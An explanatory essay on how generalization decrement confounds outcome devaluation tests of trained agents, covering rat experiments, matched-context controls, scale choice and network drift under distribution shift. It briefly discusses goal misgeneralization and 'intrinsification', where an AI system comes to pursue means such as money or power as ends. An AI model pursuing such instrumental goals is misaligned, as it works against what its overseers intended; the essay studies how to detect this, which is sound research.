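# Generalization decrement in outcome devaluation tests of artificial agents

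## Devaluation tests and the problem of a changed test situation

An outcome devaluation test examines why an agent performs an action. The experimenter teaches the agent an action that earns some outcome, lowers the value of that outcome, and then checks whether the agent performs the action less. If it does, experimenters usually conclude that the agent was acting to get the outcome. Psychologists devised the test for rats in the early 1980s. The same logic applies to artificial agents, such as a neural network that has learned to play a game. For these agents, the test bears on whether a system that has learned to do one thing as a means to another still does it only as a means.

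Animals and networks often respond less when the situation changes, whatever the outcome is worth. Psychologists call this generalization decrement. A devaluation test almost always changes the situation somewhat, if only because the outcome is no longer delivered, so responding can fall because the outcome has lost value, because the test is unfamiliar, or both. Researchers who work with rats have developed controls for this over decades, but no published study appears to have applied all of them to a trained deep network. Conclusions about networks therefore rely on inference from related experiments.

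### A rat, a lever and a food pellet

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits the standard version of the devaluation test to the psychologists Adams and Dickinson. In this version, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The rat might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press automatically. Its behavior during training would look the same in either case.

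The experimenter then devalues the pellets without involving the lever. One method is to let the rat eat pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until it refuses the pellets. A gentler method is to feed the rat pellets until it has had enough. Either way, pressing the lever never produces an unwanted pellet. If the rat later presses less, it must have combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. De Wit and colleagues state the requirements more generally: the agent must know what the action brings, judge the outcome by its current needs, and use that judgement to decide whether to act.

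Finally, experimenters return the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing it no longer produces pellets. They withhold the pellets to prevent further learning. If pellets still came, even a rat that pressed out of habit would soon stop, because each press would produce a pellet it now finds disgusting. Experimenters then could not tell from its stopping why it had pressed before.

Rats press less in any extinction test because no pellets arrive, so the experimenter needs a control group. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design. Control rats receive the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they form no aversion to the pellets. The experimenter then tests both groups with the lever under the same conditions and draws a conclusion from the difference in how much they press.

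Feeding to satiety needs its own control, because a full animal may press less for anything. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice had an hour of free access to either the pellets they had worked for or ordinary grain, then took a five-minute test, and swapped conditions the next day. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a stricter control. The mice drank one of two flavours of the same liquid food, only one of which they had earned by pressing, and the experimenters checked that the amounts drunk did not differ.

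After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued pellet. After long training, they often keep pressing even though they would refuse the pellet, and psychologists call this behaviour a habit. The amount of training needed to form a habit depends heavily on the procedure. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when rats can press at any time during a long session. He also reports that rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone still pressed less when the pellet was devalued, even after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses.

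### A network that collects keys

An artificial counterpart could be a computer game in which an agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Each opened chest earns one point, and keys earn nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze with these rules. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on a similar maze, but they never changed the value of a chest.

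A neural network controls the agent. At each step, it receives an observation, here a picture of the maze and the keys in hand, and returns a probability for each possible move. The rule that turns the agent's observations into these probabilities is its policy, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The game's points are the reward, which the network is trained to collect more of. An episode is one run through a maze, from the starting position until the last chest opens or time runs out. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its policy. An experimenter can freeze the weights by turning off these adjustments, which keeps the policy the same whatever happens next.

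The three stages of the rat experiment translate fairly directly to a network. The network first learns to collect keys and open chests. In a separate phase, the experimenter places the agent among chests, with keys already in its possession and none on the floor, and gives it no reward, or even subtracts a point, for each chest it opens. The weights continue to change during this phase. The experimenter then freezes the weights, returns the agent to a maze with keys on the floor and chests that no longer open, and counts the keys it picks up. Freezing the weights already prevents the lasting learning that the extinction test guards against in rats, although a network with a memory can still adjust its behaviour within an episode.

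The devaluation test is meant to show what role keys have come to play for the agent. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) call a goal instrumental if it is a means to an end and terminal if it is an end in itself. In their example, an assistant that sees only that a woman chose vegetables over ice cream cannot tell whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. The key-collecting agent's behavior in training is ambiguous in the same way. Keys gave it no reward but were the only way to open a chest, so a policy that pursues keys for themselves and one that pursues them to open chests could have scored about equally well.

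An agent can perform badly if its reward function treats a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues construct a world with a waiting state that gives no reward, a stepping stone that loses the agent one point per step, and a goal that gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to a long wait. The best policy passes through the stepping stone to reach the goal. If a reward function credits the stepping stone with even a twentieth of M, the policy that maximises it can stay there forever. Under the true reward, that policy then loses one point at every step, which is the worst average possible in this world.

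Reward functions can misstate what people want. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues raise a related worry about what the agent itself pursues. They use "intrinsification" to describe how something like money or power, at first a means to an assigned task, becomes an AI system's lasting objective. A devaluation test looks like a natural way to check for this.

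If the agent keeps collecting keys after the chests have lost their value, that suggests it has come to pursue keys for their own sake. If it collects fewer, that suggests it pursued them only for the chests. But persistence could also come from something like the rat's habit. An agent can store an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring without storing what the action leads to. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that such stored values adapt to a local change in the world only after extensive new learning. The estimate for picking up a key could therefore stay high long after chests had stopped giving reward, even if keys had not become a goal in any richer sense.

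### A fall that has nothing to do with value

Generalization decrement is a fall in a learned response because the test situation differs from the training situation. Oxford University Press' *Glossary* for a textbook on learning describes it as a response learned to one stimulus carrying over less well to another when the two are made to differ. In *Do long delay conditioned stimuli develop inhibitory properties?*, rats that moved to a different chamber for a later stage of training made about 15% fewer responses than rats that stayed in the same chamber, even though nothing had been devalued. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* attributes such a drop to a failure of the original learning to transfer to the new place, and notes that familiarizing animals with both places beforehand reduces it. The drop therefore need not mean that the animal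 has quickly learned that responding is no longer rewarded.

In machine learning, a changed test situation is called a distribution shift, meaning that the network now receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution. Trained agents often behave unpredictably under a distribution shift, according to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), which gives mechanical wear on a robot as an everyday cause. Langosco and colleagues distinguish two failures that can result. The agent may competently pursue something other than what its trainers intended, or it may fail to take useful actions. It is mostly the second failure that can be mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

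Suppose an agent picks up nine in ten keys during training and five in ten after the chests lose their value. The experimenter concludes that keys had only instrumental value to the agent. But the same drop can occur even if the network had learned to collect keys regardless of chests and devaluation did not change that tendency.

The test maze may look different from the training mazes. If its walls are grey instead of brown, the network may respond to some of the keys as it would to bare floor, and the agent walks past them. A missing reward signal can have a similar effect if the network receives the latest reward as an input, because training never included a long run of zeros while the agent held several keys. A frozen network without a reward input is not affected in this way. Episodes also last longer in the test. Many training episodes ended when the last chest opened, but when the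 chests stay shut, every episode runs until time is up, and the agent accumulates more keys than the screen ever showed in training. The agent may then start to circle or get stuck against a wall, and the experimenter counts fewer keys per hundred steps.

The value of the chests does not cause this drop. A copy of the network for which the chests had kept their value would show the same drop in the same maze. An experimenter looking for intrinsification who mistook the drop for an effect of devaluation would report, reassuringly, that intrinsification had not happened.

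*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop in key collecting that needs careful interpretation. A language-model agent navigated small grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs. This suggests that the agent collected the key mainly for its use. General confusion is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because the agent still reached its destination in 98.9% of the runs without a door. But removing the door also changed the agent's input. Nor was this a devaluation test, because the experiment changed the key's usefulness while the destination kept its value. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure at a task may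 reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal, and the same caution applies to an agent that stops collecting keys.

The opposite error occurs when the devaluation fails to carry over to the test, so that an agent that does act for the outcome appears indifferent to its value. Something similar may explain a result in *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*. Rats that had eaten their fill of one food pressed less on its lever in two settings but not in a third, which they associated with junk food, although their overall pressing did not differ between the three.

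## Separating a change in value from a change in the test

Suppose again that an agent picked up nine in ten keys during training and picks up five in ten after the chests have lost their value. Both the worth of a chest and the test context changed between those two counts. The test context is everything the agent receives during the test: its observations, any reward signals, and the length and structure of the episodes. Write R(c, v) for the response rate in context c when the outcome has value v. The experimenter has measured R(train, high), which is 0.9, and R(test, low), which is 0.5. The fall between them splits into two parts:

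R(train, high) − R(test, low) = [R(train, high) − R(test, high)] + [R(test, high) − R(test, low)]

The first bracket is the generalization decrement, because only the context changes within it, and the second is the devaluation effect, because only the value changes. The equation always holds because R(test, high) cancels. But R(test, high) is the rate at which an agent would collect keys in the altered test if chests were still worth a point, and an experimenter who tests only devalued agents never observes it. The whole fall is generalization decrement if this rate is 0.5, and a devaluation effect if it is 0.9. If it is 0.8, the new context accounts for 0.1 of the fall and the loss of value for 0.3.

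A matched-context control provides the missing response rate, R(test, high). This comparison agent takes the test under the same altered conditions, but its outcome keeps its value. The experimenter subtracts the devalued agent's rate from the control's and does not need the training rate. The epidemiologists Renson and Westreich (2025) make the same point about studies of policies and treatments in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* When treatment is assigned at random, comparing the groups afterwards is enough, and using before-and-after differences is usually less efficient. Two copies of a trained network are matched even more closely than randomized groups, which are alike only on average, because the copies start out identical.

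The result applies only to the test context. An experimenter could also have split the fall using R(train, low), and the two splits agree only if devaluation has the same effect in both contexts. Bouton describes rats in which the effect differed. They learned to press a lever in one chamber, then pressed it in a second chamber for so long that it became a habit there. After the pellets were devalued in both chambers, the rats still pressed out of habit in the second, but their pressing in the first was sensitive to the devaluation. In another experiment, pressing was also sensitive in a third chamber where the rats had never been trained. So a devaluation effect in an unfamiliar test does not prove that the agent was acting for the outcome under its training conditions.

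### What a frozen network can register

In one limiting case, the experimenter freezes the trained network and then edits the game's scoring so that chests earn nothing. The agent receives no reward signal, and its picture of the maze doesn't show the change in scoring, so the experimenter knows without a control that the edit can't affect the agent's behavior.

Suppose the test is run twice, once with chests worth a point and once with chests worth nothing. The agent's first observation is drawn from the same set of mazes in both runs, so the policy assigns the same probabilities to the first move. The same move then leads to the same next picture, because the score affects neither the maze nor what the agent sees of it. The same holds at every later step, so each possible episode has the same probability in both runs. R(test, high) therefore equals R(test, low), and the devaluation effect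 is zero. If key collecting still falls by more than chance variation between episodes, the cause must be the altered inputs, to which networks often respond in unexpected ways.

The same argument applies to an agent that keeps collecting keys. Its persistence is not evidence that it has formed a habit or that keys have become a goal, because it never received any information about the chests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. An experimenter applying this standard has to give the system some means of adapting before its failure to adapt counts as evidence.

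Freezing the weights is not enough to satisfy the argument's conditions, because a recurrent network carries internal activity from one step to the next and can learn through that activity. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that when such a network is trained on a broad range of problems that each require learning, it acquires its own learning procedure, which runs in its activity and can continue after the weights are frozen. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports a similar division in animals. In a task where the better option kept switching, learning across sessions relied on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, while learning within a session relied on ongoing activity there. A frozen network with a memory and a reward input could therefore learn during the test that chests give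 no reward and collect fewer keys for that reason, which would be a real devaluation effect.

A network's action probabilities depend on its weights, its memory and its current inputs, so devaluation can affect its behavior only by changing one of the three. The experimenter might update the weights in a room where opening a chest loses the agent a point, let the agent carry over the memory of an episode in which chests gave no reward, or change the inputs by marking every worthless chest with a red cross.

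These changes can all disturb behaviour for reasons unrelated to value. Weight updates in a room with no keys on the floor may erode the agent's ability to find keys. An episode without reward may leave the agent's memory in a state that never occurred in training, and a red cross is a shape the network has never seen. The comparison agent must therefore undergo the same change in a way that doesn't affect the outcome's value. If it skips the devaluation phase, the experimenter can use it to measure how the test maze affects key collecting but not how the extra updates do, and will count any damage from the updates as a devaluation effect.

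The two-flavour feeding in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* is a model for separating a change in value from a change in the test. Every mouse took the test once after eating each flavour, in an order balanced across mice, so the two tests differed only in whether the mouse had filled up on the food it had earned.

### What a second action adds

An experimenter can also look for the missing rate within the same agent. Suppose the maze holds red keys for red chests and blue keys for blue chests, and the experimenter devalues only the red chests. Picking up blue keys is then a non-devalued action that the agent performs in the same session. If grey walls or overlong episodes disrupt the agent, it should collect fewer blue keys too, even though the blue chests have kept their value. The experimenter can use the fall in blue keys to estimate the generalization decrement and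 subtract it from the fall in red keys.

Comparing two actions within one agent has an advantage over using a separate comparison agent. Both actions come from the same weights and the same memory in the same episode, so general damage from the devaluation phase affects both, including damage that a carelessly built control agent would have escaped. If only the number of red keys collected falls, this also suggests that the agent connects each kind of key with its own chest, since an agent that had merely become worse at moving through mazes would pick up fewer keys of both colours.

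This comparison also assumes that the altered context would have reduced both actions equally. Statisticians have studied this assumption closely because economists and epidemiologists rely on it whenever they compare the change in a region that adopted a policy with the change in a region that did not. The method is called difference-in-differences, and its assumption, called parallel trends, is that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the policy. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates this as the claim that the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same size had neither received the treatment. For the agent, this means assuming that if it collected 30 more red keys than blue ones in training, it would also have collected 30 more in the test had all chests kept their value. The test data cannot confirm this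 because R(test, high), the red-key rate in the test with valued chests, is again missing.

The assumption can fail in many ways. Red keys may lie further from the starting point, the network may have learned to collect them later in training, or red may stand out less against grey walls. The agent might then collect blue keys as before but miss a third of the red ones, without any change in value. Epidemiologists use negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect, in much the same way as a non-devalued action. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, describe the assumption of equal bias in the two outcomes as restrictive and probably unrealistic. They also warn that the bias can be small in the control but substantial in the outcome of interest. A drop in red keys with a steady count of blue ones is therefore weaker evidence of a change in value than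 it appears.

The non-devalued outcome must also keep its value. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that feeding people one food until they are full can make the other food less appealing too, so responding for it also falls. The experimenter then subtracts this fall as if it were generalization decrement and underestimates the devaluation effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, so that one outcome came to mean a loss while the other went on paying. Even then, the participants whose responding looked most habitual tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked least well. A network could have the same problem if it learned from the red chests that chests in general take away points.

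The opposite error arises when the actions compete for time. An agent that stops fetching red keys has more steps left for blue ones, so it may fetch more blue keys because it fetches fewer red ones. Comparing the two changes then counts the same effect twice.

### When the scale decides the verdict

The altered context can affect both actions equally in different senses. Suppose the agent has 100 opportunities to perform each action before and after the change. Responses fall from 60 to 27 for action A, whose outcome the experimenter devalued, and from 30 to 10 for action B, whose outcome kept its value.

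By subtraction, A lost 33 responses and B lost 20, so devaluation seems to have removed a further 13 from A. By proportion, A kept 45% of its responses and B only 33%, so devaluation seems to have protected A, which makes no sense if it lowered the outcome's worth. Renson and Westreich give formulas for predicting A's responses without devaluation. If the context removes a fixed number of responses, A should have fallen to 60 − 20 = 40. If it removes a fixed share, A should have fallen to 60 × 10/30 = 20. They add that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale.

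| Scale | Change in A | Change in B | A expected without devaluation | A observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | loses 33 | loses 20 | 40 | 27 |
| Proportion | keeps 45% | keeps 33% | 20 | 27 |
| Log-odds | falls by 1.40 | falls by 1.35 | 28 | 27 |

Psychologists have long known about this problem and have mostly ignored it. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which recall drops further in one condition than in another. The researcher wants to know how fast the stored information decays, but recall measures this only indirectly. Loftus showed that the same four data points can mean that forgetting was faster in the first condition, slower, or equally fast in both, depending on the curve that links information to recall.

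Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an example from driving. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An interaction is removable if rescaling the measurements, while preserving their order, can eliminate it. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, three invented experiments with different kinds of interaction. Only four people recognised the removable one. Of 66 significant interactions in one year of a journal on ageing, only four could not be removed by any such rescaling.

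Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a case that closely resembles the one above. A mentoring programme reduces the share of remote employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The reduction is much larger for on-site employees in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but much larger for remote employees as a share of the original risk (76% against 30%). It is also larger for remote employees in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan advise choosing the scale to suit the question. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible should use percentage points, whereas someone interested in underlying job dissatisfaction has reason to use log-odds.

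### Log-odds and the softmax

A devaluation test asks what happens inside the agent, and for many networks this favours log-odds. The log-odds of an action with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so it is zero at 50% and negative below that. Policy networks commonly end in a function called the softmax. The network computes a score z for each action, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

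π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The log-odds of action a then equal z_a minus a term that depends only on the scores of the other actions. If something lowers z_a by 1 and leaves the other scores alone, the log-odds of a fall by 1, whatever its probability was. Equal changes in score therefore produce equal changes in log-odds, but not in percentage points. In the example, the log-odds of A fell by 1.40 and those of B by 1.35. If the context had lowered both by 1.35, the agent would have performed A 28 times instead of 27, so on this scale there is almost nothing left for devaluation to explain.

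Loftus noted that the warning about scales no longer applies when researchers know the exact function from the hidden quantity to the response, because they can then convert their measurements and analyse the hidden quantity directly. Nobody knows this function for a rat, but an experimenter can read a network's scores directly at every step.

Log-odds computed from counts are less reliable. They depend on how many opportunities the agent had, and that number often depends on how an opportunity is defined. If the same responses came from 200 opportunities instead of 100, the expected number for A drops from 28 to about 23, and devaluation again appears to have increased responding. Picking up a key also takes many moves in many different positions, so the log-odds of the final count do not correspond to the score of any single move. The softmax gives a reason to measure in log-odds, but an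 unfamiliar maze may not lower every score by the same amount. If it halves every score, for example, the actions with the highest scores lose the most.

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that parallel trends hold under every order-preserving rescaling of the outcome essentially only if treatment is as good as randomly assigned, if outcomes without treatment have a stable distribution over time, or if the population is a mixture of groups that each meet one of these conditions. Actions A and B started at 60 and 30 responses, so they do not resemble two random halves of one group. Responding is not stable either, because a generalization decrement is a change that would have happened without devaluation. So when an experimenter uses a non-devalued action because the test disrupts behaviour, the choice of scale usually matters.

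### Too few responses to compare

Scale problems are worst near zero. Lowering an action's log-odds by 1 takes its probability from 50% to 27%, but from 2% to only 0.7%. If the agent rarely performed B even in training, B's rate can barely fall, and subtracting B's drop from A's will leave a difference that looks like an effect of devaluation but arises only because A started higher.

Subtraction can even predict a negative number of responses, which is impossible. If B loses 20 responses and A began with only 15, the expected number for A is −5. Roth and Sant'Anna based a statistical test on such predictions. In American wage data from 2007 to 2015, the number of jobs paying roughly $5 to $7 an hour fell by more in the comparison states than the total number of such jobs at the outset in the states that raised their minimum wage. Subtraction would therefore predict negative employment at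 those wages, so parallel trends could not have held on every scale.

A matched-context control does not solve this problem. Suppose the test maze is so strange that the comparison agent picks up two keys in a hundred and the devalued agent picks up one. The outcome's value may strongly affect the agent's behavior in ordinary mazes, but this difference is too small to detect. Wagenmakers and colleagues note that tests have very little power when performance is this extreme, and that researchers should not use them to argue that an effect is absent. The experimenter then needs either a less disruptive test or the network's scores, which can keep falling after the responses have almost disappeared.

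### Comparing an action with itself

When response rates are not near the floor, a matched-context control avoids most scale problems because it compares the same action in the same context. If the comparison agent performs A 40 times and the devalued agent 27 times, the devalued agent's count is lower on every scale that preserves order. Loftus notes more generally that such simple differences remain interpretable when many interactions do not. The scale still affects how much of the fall the experimenter attributes to devaluation, which is 39% by subtraction, 42% by log-odds and 49% by proportion.

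Experimenters can get much of the same benefit with two actions by counterbalancing, which means devaluing one outcome for half of the subjects and the other outcome for the rest. de Wit and colleagues did this with people who had learned to avoid mild shocks to either wrist. They disconnected the left stimulator for some participants and the right one for others, then checked whether people still responded to prevent a shock that could no longer come. With networks, the experimenter can devalue red chests for half of the copies and blue chests for the other half. Each action can then be counted both in copies for which its outcome lost value and in copies for which it did not, all in the same test maze. If red keys are harder to see against grey walls, this affects both halves equally.

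### Choice tests and drift towards chance

Some experimenters let the subject choose between two options instead of counting responses to each. This removes the error caused by a general slowing of responses, since a slower subject still has to choose, but random choice can now be mistaken for an effect of devaluation. Suppose an agent chooses option 1 on 80% of trials during training, then on 50% of trials in a test after the experimenter devalues that option's outcome. The drop could mean that the agent now values the outcome less, or that it no longer recognises either option and is choosing at random.

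Looking at the other option does not help, because its share necessarily rises from 20% to 50%. Changing the scale does not help either, because one option still falls and the other still rises under any rescaling. This pattern can arise without value playing any part.

The solution is to devalue each outcome in turn. Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, did so with monkeys. The animals first learned 60 pairs of pictures in which one picture always earned food. For half of the pairs the food was of one kind, such as half a peanut, and for the other half it was another, such as an M&M. In a choice test of 30 trials, each trial set a peanut picture against an M&M picture. The monkeys took the test once on an ordinary day and again two days later, after eating their fill of one of the foods. In other weeks they ate their fill of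 the other food. Murray and colleagues combined the results in a single score:

proportion shifted = [(F1_N − F1_D) + (F2_N − F2_D)] / (F1_N + F2_N)

F1 is the number of times the monkey chose pictures for food 1 in the weeks when food 1 was devalued, and F2 is the same for food 2. N marks the ordinary day and D marks the devaluation day.

If a subject drifts from an 80/20 preference to random choice over 30 choices, its choices of food 1 fall from 24 to 15 when food 1 is devalued, a shift of 9. Its choices of food 2 rise from 6 to 15 when food 2 is devalued, a shift of −9, so the score is zero. A subject that responds to value might go from 24 to 9 when food 1 is devalued and from 6 to 2 when food 2 is devalued, which gives (15 + 4) / 30, or 0.63. The shifts cancel for any drift that is the same in both tests, not only drift towards chance, because the two shares always add up to one. Any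 change the altered context causes in option 1's share is therefore matched by an equal and opposite change in option 2's.

A subject that chooses at random in the test scores zero even if it would have avoided the devalued food under familiar conditions, so a zero is evidence of habit only if the subject can still choose sensibly in the test. Murray and colleagues had to check this because they were also switching off small parts of the monkeys' brains with a drug. They ran sessions in which a monkey received the drug but no extra food, and waited in its chair for as long as the feeding would have taken. Its usual preference between the two foods did not change. The equivalent for a network is to run the choice test in the altered context with both outcomes at full value. If the agent still chooses option 1 about 80% of the time, the test has not changed its preference, and the new context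 alone cannot explain a later shift to 50%.

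## Why a trained network responds differently to unfamiliar inputs

An experimenter without a matched-context control might try to calculate R(test, high), the rate at which the agent would respond in the altered test if the outcome had kept its value. This would require a theory of how learned responses carry over to new inputs. Psychologists have worked on such theories for decades, and machine-learning researchers have since studied how this happens in deep networks. Some of their results imply that responding should fall in an unfamiliar test, and others that it can rise.

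### Similarity and shared features

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for how a response spreads from one stimulus to another. It falls exponentially with the distance d between them:

g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here g is the response to the new stimulus as a share of the response to the trained one, and k sets how steeply g falls with distance. If a stimulus one unit away gets half the response, a stimulus two units away gets a quarter. The distance is psychological, so researchers estimate it from how similar the stimuli seem to the subjects.

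Shepard derived the law from an inference problem. Suppose a bird eats a good berry. Berries within some range of sizes are good, but the bird doesn't know how wide the range is or where it begins. If the range has width s and is equally likely to lie anywhere that includes the first berry's size, the probability that it also includes a size differing from the first by d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is larger than s. Averaging this probability over the possible widths gives a curve that falls as d increases. The curve is exactly exponential if the widths have the probability density k²s·exp(−ks).

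According to *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, the exponential curve fits a wide range of data very well, but Shepard's original version covers only one trained stimulus and one new one, each a point in a continuous space. An agent trained in thousands of mazes has no single training stimulus from which to measure the distance d.

Other theories, such as McLaren and Mackintosh's, treat each stimulus as a set of elements and relate similarity to the proportion that two stimuli share. The psychologist John Pearce calculates similarity by multiplying the proportion of the trained pattern's elements that are present in the test by the proportion of the test pattern's elements that were present in training. If a trained pattern has ten elements and the test removes four, similarity is 6/10 × 6/6 = 0.6. If the test replaces those four with new ones, similarity is 6/10 × 6/10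 = 0.36. On this account, repainting the maze's brown walls grey should reduce responding more than leaving them blank.

Shared parts can also produce Shepard's curve. *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning* derives a roughly exponential gradient from a network that has one input for each feature and one for each pair of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, for a total of 55 inputs. Removing the features one at a time leaves 45 inputs, then 36, 28 and 21, so each step removes about a fifth to a quarter of the remaining inputs.

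### Ten features and a bias

A very simple policy shows how missing features affect a response probability. Suppose the policy decides whether to go for a key, and the training maze has ten features that each add 0.4 to the score for doing so. The policy also has a bias of −1, which is the part of the score that does not depend on the input. With n features present, the probability of going for the key is:

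p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4n − 1)))

With all ten features, the score is 3 and the probability is 0.95. If the test removes four, the score is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. If it removes eight, the score is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. The calculation does not use the value of the outcome.

The first four missing features lower the probability by 0.15 and the next four lower it by 0.35, although each group lowers the log-odds by the same 1.6. A strongly trained response can therefore remain almost as likely after a moderate change but become much less likely after a larger one. An experimenter who sees little effect in a mildly altered maze can't assume that the effect will be just as small in the real test.

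Missing features can also raise responding. Suppose two further features indicate that a chest is within reach, and each has a weight of −0.75 because opening the chest earned more reward in training than fetching another key. With all twelve features present, the score is 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If the test maze has no chests nearby, these two features disappear and the probability rises to 0.95. If the four positive features disappear as well, the agent has lost half of its inputs, but the probability of going for a key is 0.80, almost the same as with all twelve.

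Animals sometimes respond more to an unfamiliar stimulus too. After training with two similar stimuli, only one of which brings food, they often respond most to a new stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. The new stimulus can keep many of the features that favour responding while losing more of those that discourage it.

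Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, trained small networks on the same tasks that experimenters had given to animals. When tested with new stimuli, the networks reproduced the animals' ordinary gradients, peak shift and the effects of stimulus intensity. The simple policy above also responds to intensity. If no chest is nearby and every positive feature becomes a quarter stronger, perhaps because the test maze is brighter, the score rises from 3 to 4 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.98.

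The testing procedure can also change the generalization gradient. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* reports that a simple network reproduces the effect of extinction testing on peak shift. This matters for an agent that keeps learning during a devaluation test, because these tests usually withhold the outcome.

### Drift towards the training average

Deep networks have too many weights for an experimenter to work out the effect of a missing feature by hand, but Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant tends to be close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input, which is the answer with the lowest average loss on the training data. For an image classifier, that answer is the frequency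 of each class in the training data. If one training image in ten showed a car, the probability the network gives to "car" drifts towards 10% as images become less familiar, whatever they show.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions and two types of architecture. The unfamiliar inputs included photographs with added noise, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and product reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second, simpler model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The better this model did, the closer the first network's outputs were to the constant. The finding applies to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, and to tests in which the mix of correct answers stays about the same.

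The explanation resembles the ten-feature example. Each layer of a trained network responds mainly to the few directions of variation that mattered in training. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what several networks would produce from the biases alone, and the result was close to the best constant answer. They also tested networks that predict a range around each answer. These ranges grew wider on unfamiliar inputs, which shows that the outputs were not merely shrinking towards zero.

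Later work supports the idea that the signal shrinks for unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that the internal features of unfamiliar inputs cluster near zero after ordinary training. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) proved a version of this for networks trained so long that all examples of a class have nearly the same features. In that version, the outputs for unfamiliar inputs become equal across classes, which matches the training average only if the classes were equally common.

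### What drift would do to a policy

Kang and colleagues did not test agents that act over many steps, but their finding has a clear implication for a policy that learns by imitating recorded actions. Such a policy usually learns by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss that image classifiers use. If action a makes up a share f(a) of the recorded actions, a policy that ignores its input and always gives action a the probability q(a) has an average loss of:

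−Σ_a f(a) ln q(a)

This is smallest when q(a) = f(a) for every action. The policy's action probabilities should therefore drift towards the actions' frequencies in training.

Suppose half of all training scenes have a key straight ahead. The agent steps forward in 90% of these scenes and in 10% of the others, so it steps forward half the time overall. If an altered maze halves the part of the score that depends on the input, the odds of stepping forward when a key is ahead drop from 9:1 to 3:1, which lowers the probability from 90% to 75%. In scenes without a key ahead, the probability rises from 10% to 25%. If that part of the score falls to zero, both probabilities are 50%.

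The experimenter's conclusion then depends on what they count. The agent collects fewer keys because it often fails to step towards them, but it takes the same total number of forward steps as long as the test contains the same mix of scenes. Drift would increase the count of an action that the agent had rarely performed in the scenes used for the test.

When inputs are unfamiliar, the predictions of an agent that learns from reward may drift towards the average reward for each option. Kang and colleagues tested this with an image task that gave 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The agent used a network to predict the reward for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so an agent whose predictions drift towards the averages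 should tend to decline. The agent declined more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which had never learned to decline, kept choosing labels.

By the same logic, an agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted reward could repeat one action indefinitely. If pressing a lever had the highest average return in training, full drift would make the agent press at every step. For a policy that learns directly from reward, the best constant policy is the fixed set of action probabilities that earns the most reward, which may not match how often the agent took each action. Kang and colleagues left both kinds of agent to future work.

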